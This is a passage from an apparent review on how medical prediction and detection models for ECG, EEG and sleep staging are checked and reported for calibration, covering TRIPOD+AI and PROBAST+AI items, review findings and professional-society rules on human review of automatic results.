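Medical journals expect research papers to follow reporting checklists, which mention calibration by name. Professional societies advise their members on how far to rely on automatic readings, and their rules are mainly about which results a person has to check.

### Checklists for prediction models

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 items that authors should report about a medical prediction model. This means any model that estimates the probability that a patient has a condition or will develop it. Several items bear on calibration:

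- **12e:** list all performance measures and plots, "eg, discrimination, calibration, clinical utility".
- **12f and 24:** describe any recalibration during testing, and the results afterwards.
- **13:** explain any balancing of the classes and any later steps "to recalibrate the model or the model predictions".
- **15:** specify whether the output is a probability or a label, and how the thresholds were chosen.
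- **23a:** give performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

Item 12e requires authors to list the measures they used but gives calibration only as an example, so a paper that reported only an AUROC could satisfy the literal wording. Collins and colleagues describe the items as minimum reporting recommendations, which do not prescribe how to evaluate a model. Item 13 applies more directly to seizure detection, where developers often balance the classes.

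The glossary recommends a plot of observed against predicted values with a smooth curve, which avoids the choice of bins that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on. It also mentions the calibration slope. To find the slope, researchers fit a line on the log-odds scale:

log(q/(1 − q)) = a + b · log(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the stated probability, q is how often the condition is actually present, a is the intercept, and b is the slope. A calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, the probabilities are too extreme, and a stated 98% corresponds to about 88%. If b is 1 and a is negative, every probability is too high, as in the heart-pump study. Temperature scaling can correct the first fault but not the second, so a developer learns more from a and b than from an ECE.

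*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool for judging such studies, has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. One is whether developers who balanced the classes then recalibrated the model. Another is whether they tested it on data "without correction for imbalance". The table gives rough answers for three models described earlier.

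| Model | Recalibrated after balancing? | Tested without balancing? |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-pump ECG model (Ozek and colleagues) | Yes, with Platt scaling | Yes, 8.72% of patients had the condition |
| Adult seizure detector (Borovac and colleagues) | Only with temperature scaling, which cannot undo the shift | No, seizures were 17% of test segments but 6.3% of recording time |
| Children's seizure detector (Seoni and colleagues) | Dropout tuned on balanced data | No, half of the test segments were seizures |

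A "no" is a warning, but it does not automatically give a study a bad rating. Moons and colleagues also rate how a model was built separately from how it was tested, because the test of a poorly built model can still be trustworthy.

A third question asks whether researchers evaluated performance appropriately, "for example, calibration, discrimination, and net benefit". Net benefit measures how useful a model is at the probability threshold t where a clinician would act:

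Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of patients correctly flagged, FP the number wrongly flagged, and n the number tested. A threshold of 10% means that the clinician would accept nine unnecessary ultrasounds to find one case. Suppose 87 of 1,000 patients have a weak heart. A calibrated model puts 200 patients above 10%, including 60 of the cases, and its net benefit is 0.044. A second model ranks patients identically, but its probabilities are too high. It puts 600 above 10%, including 84 cases, and its net benefit is 0.027. The two models have the same AUROC, and the second is less useful only because it is miscalibrated. (Testing everyone would score −0.014.)

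### Which checklist fits which classifier

STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare an AI test's results with a reference diagnosis. It was published in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025, according to its entry in the EQUATOR Network's guideline library, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). It suits studies of a watch that shows "AF" or "normal". Under its parent guideline, STARD 2015, authors should already report how they handled indeterminate results, the main difficulty in comparing AF watches.

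TRIPOD+AI fits better when a model estimates a probability for each patient, such as the risk of AF within 12 months. A study of an ECG network that outputs both a probability and a label could reasonably use both checklists.

Both checklists are designed for one result per patient, so they suit seizure detectors and sleep stagers less well. A sleep stager, for example, labels about 1,000 epochs a night. An extension called TRIPOD-Cluster covers grouped data, such as patients within hospitals, and researchers could apply the same approach to segments within patients.

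The checklists also do not cover deferral. Under item 15 of TRIPOD+AI, authors explain their classification thresholds, but no item covers the share of cases the software classifies rather than defers, or its accuracy on those cases. Under item 8b, authors report the qualifications of the people who judged the outcome when that takes subjective interpretation, but not how often those people disagreed, which can matter more for intensive care EEG.

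### How often studies report calibration

*Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a review not limited to ECGs, found that only 31 of 69 studies (45%) reported any calibration metric. The review says the TRIPOD guideline requires calibration, but the wording of item 12e is weaker than that.

Even studies that report calibration may provide little evidence that a model is well calibrated. For several models that the review calls well calibrated, it cites a Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which checks whether predicted and observed numbers of cases differ by more than chance. A model can pass this test in a small study simply because there are too few patients to reveal a difference.

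Reviews of ECG models find similar gaps:

- In *Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Electrocardiography for the Diagnosis of Heart Failure*, which covers one form of heart failure, none of the included studies reported a formal calibration assessment.
- *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* covers models that detect or predict AF from an ECG with a normal rhythm. Only a minority of studies gave calibration curves.
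- *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Prediction of Sudden Cardiac Death* found inconsistent reporting of calibration across 20 studies, only five of which tested the model on outside data.

The AF review also shows why the missing figures matter. One model substantially overestimated the risk of new AF in a low-risk group, an error that only a calibration check would reveal. Simply adjusting the model to that group's base rate greatly improved its calibration.

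*Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction* (Elhussain, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest ECG review, with 108 studies. It rates 36 at high risk of bias in the analysis and only 13 at low or low-to-moderate risk, and it lists incomplete reporting of calibration among the common faults. But it does not count the studies that reported calibration, and its list of performance measures to extract includes AUROC, accuracy and similar figures but not calibration.

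The evidence for EEG is thinner. Of the 53 papers that de Jong and colleagues reviewed, only three used an after-the-fact correction such as temperature scaling, one for sleep EEG and two for arrhythmias. That is few for a review restricted to papers about uncertainty, although some of the others may have measured calibration without correcting it. *Epileptic Seizure Detection Using Machine Learning*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, pools sensitivity and specificity from tables of right and wrong labels. These tables contain no probabilities, so readers cannot tell from the pooled results whether any detector's confidence was accurate.

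### What the professional societies want a person to check

In a 2020 position statement, the American Academy of Sleep Medicine supported using AI to assist with scoring. Rusanen and colleagues, citing work by the statement's lead author, Cathy Goldstein, write that clinics cannot rely on automatic sleep analysis alone and must review its results thoroughly. In their home study, technologists corrected an automatic analysis because this is common clinical practice.

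The Academy has also piloted a voluntary certification for software that scores sleep stages in adults, based on how well the software's stages agree with expert scoring. Agreement depends only on the labels, so two programs that agree with the experts equally often could earn the same certificate even if only one had a confidence value that helped identify its mistakes.

The International League Against Epilepsy and the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology issued a joint guideline on wearable seizure detectors in 2021. Most of these devices sense movement, muscle activity or heart rate instead of scalp EEG. The guideline conditionally recommends clinically validated devices for detecting tonic-clonic seizures (whole-body stiffening and jerking) when there are serious safety concerns, especially if someone can reach the person within five minutes. It advises against using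 the available devices for other seizure types. Whoever responds to an alert checks on the patient instead of reading a recording. The guideline is for people living at home, so it does not establish how much EEG a hospital reader may skip.

The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guidelines on atrial fibrillation (AF) require confirmation on an ECG before doctors diagnose the condition and start treatment. When screening detects AF, a physician must review the ECG. A single-lead ECG from a watch can be enough to confirm AF, but an alert from an optical pulse sensor is not.

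| Society | What a person has to do | Part played by the software's confidence | Errors that can escape the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Academy of Sleep Medicine | Review the automatic scoring | None | Few, if the review is thorough |
| Epilepsy League and Neurophysiology Federation | Respond to the alarm | None | Seizures that raise no alarm |
| European Society of Cardiology | Read the ECG before diagnosing AF | None | AF that the device labels normal |

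### Why the review rule changes the importance of calibration

If a technologist reviews every epoch, confidence values are useful but not essential. They can show where to review more carefully. An inaccurate value wastes time or makes a wrong label seem more credible, but the technologist still checks every label.

If the technologist reviews only some epochs, the software's confidence values determine which mistakes anyone sees. In the aSAGA example from the section on sleep staging, reviewing the least certain 40% of epochs would leave about 35 disagreements with the experts' majority unseen each night. If the confidence values carried no information, reviewing the same number of epochs would leave about 104 unseen. The software's accuracy would be the same in both cases, so a clinic that switches from full to partial review needs evidence that low confidence identifies likely errors,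 which an agreement certificate does not provide.

The AF rule lies between these cases. Under it, a doctor reads every ECG that might lead to a diagnosis, so an overconfident "AF" label should not lead to treatment by itself, although the label can sway doctors who see it. But the rule doesn't require anyone to read ECGs labelled normal, so it offers no protection if a watch's hidden probabilities are too low for older users and more of their AF is labelled "normal". Confirmation also offers no protection when a wearable alarm misses a seizure.

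### What a calibration report would contain

Together, TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI cover most of what a calibration report needs, though neither includes a template for one. The table shows what such a report might look like for a hypothetical seizure detector in intensive care.

| Part | Example entry | TRIPOD+AI item |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Probability that a 10-second segment contains a seizure. Segments between 0.03 and 0.50 go to a reader | 15 |
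| Population | 150 consecutive patients at four hospitals that supplied no training data | 5a, 6a, 6b |
| Base rate | Seizures made up 50% of training batches and 4% of test segments | 13, 20b |
| Expert labels | Three EEG specialists, who split two to one on 12% of segments | 8b, in part |
| Recalibration | Platt scaling on 80 other patients, with results before and after | 12f, 24 |
| Reliability | Smooth curve with a 95% band, slope, and number of segments at each probability | 12e, 23a |
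| Classes and subgroups | Separate results for "seizure" and "no seizure" labels, and by age group and hospital | 23a, 23b |
| Poor signals | No label when too many electrodes are loose | 27a |
| Rechecking | Every six months, and after any change of equipment or software | None |

The intervals need care because segments from one patient resemble one another. Suppose a detector gives 100 segments a confidence of 90% and is right on 82. If the segments were independent, the 95% interval for its accuracy would be about 75% to 89%, and the detector would appear to be overconfident. But if ten patients supplied ten segments each, the effective number of segments is smaller:

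n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of segments per patient, and ρ is the correlation between segments from the same patient. With ρ = 0.3, the 100 segments carry as much information as 27 independent ones. The interval widens to about 68–96%, which includes the stated 90%. Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by repeatedly resampling whole patients and redrawing the curve.

Calibration results for each class should group segments by the label the software assigned, because that is the label a reader sees. A hospital also needs results at the probability cut-offs it uses to decide whether a person reads a segment, since calibration can be good on average but poor at those cut-offs.

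The plan for rechecking goes beyond the checklists. Elhussain and colleagues call for assessing an ECG model's calibration over time in the settings where it is used, and for monitoring its performance for drift. A recheck needs enough cases to detect a change that matters. If a model's 90% confidence is still calibrated, its accuracy in a sample of 25 independent cases at that confidence will usually fall between about 78% and 100%, so a drop to 80% could go unnoticed. With 100 cases, the range is 84% to 96%.

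When a hospital uses deferral, its readers label only the uncertain segments, so their routine work gives no information about the confident labels, where an error does the most harm. The plan should set aside a random sample of accepted segments for a reader to label without seeing the software's answer. If the reader checks 300 segments, each from a different patient, and finds no mistakes, the error rate among accepted labels is probably below 1%.
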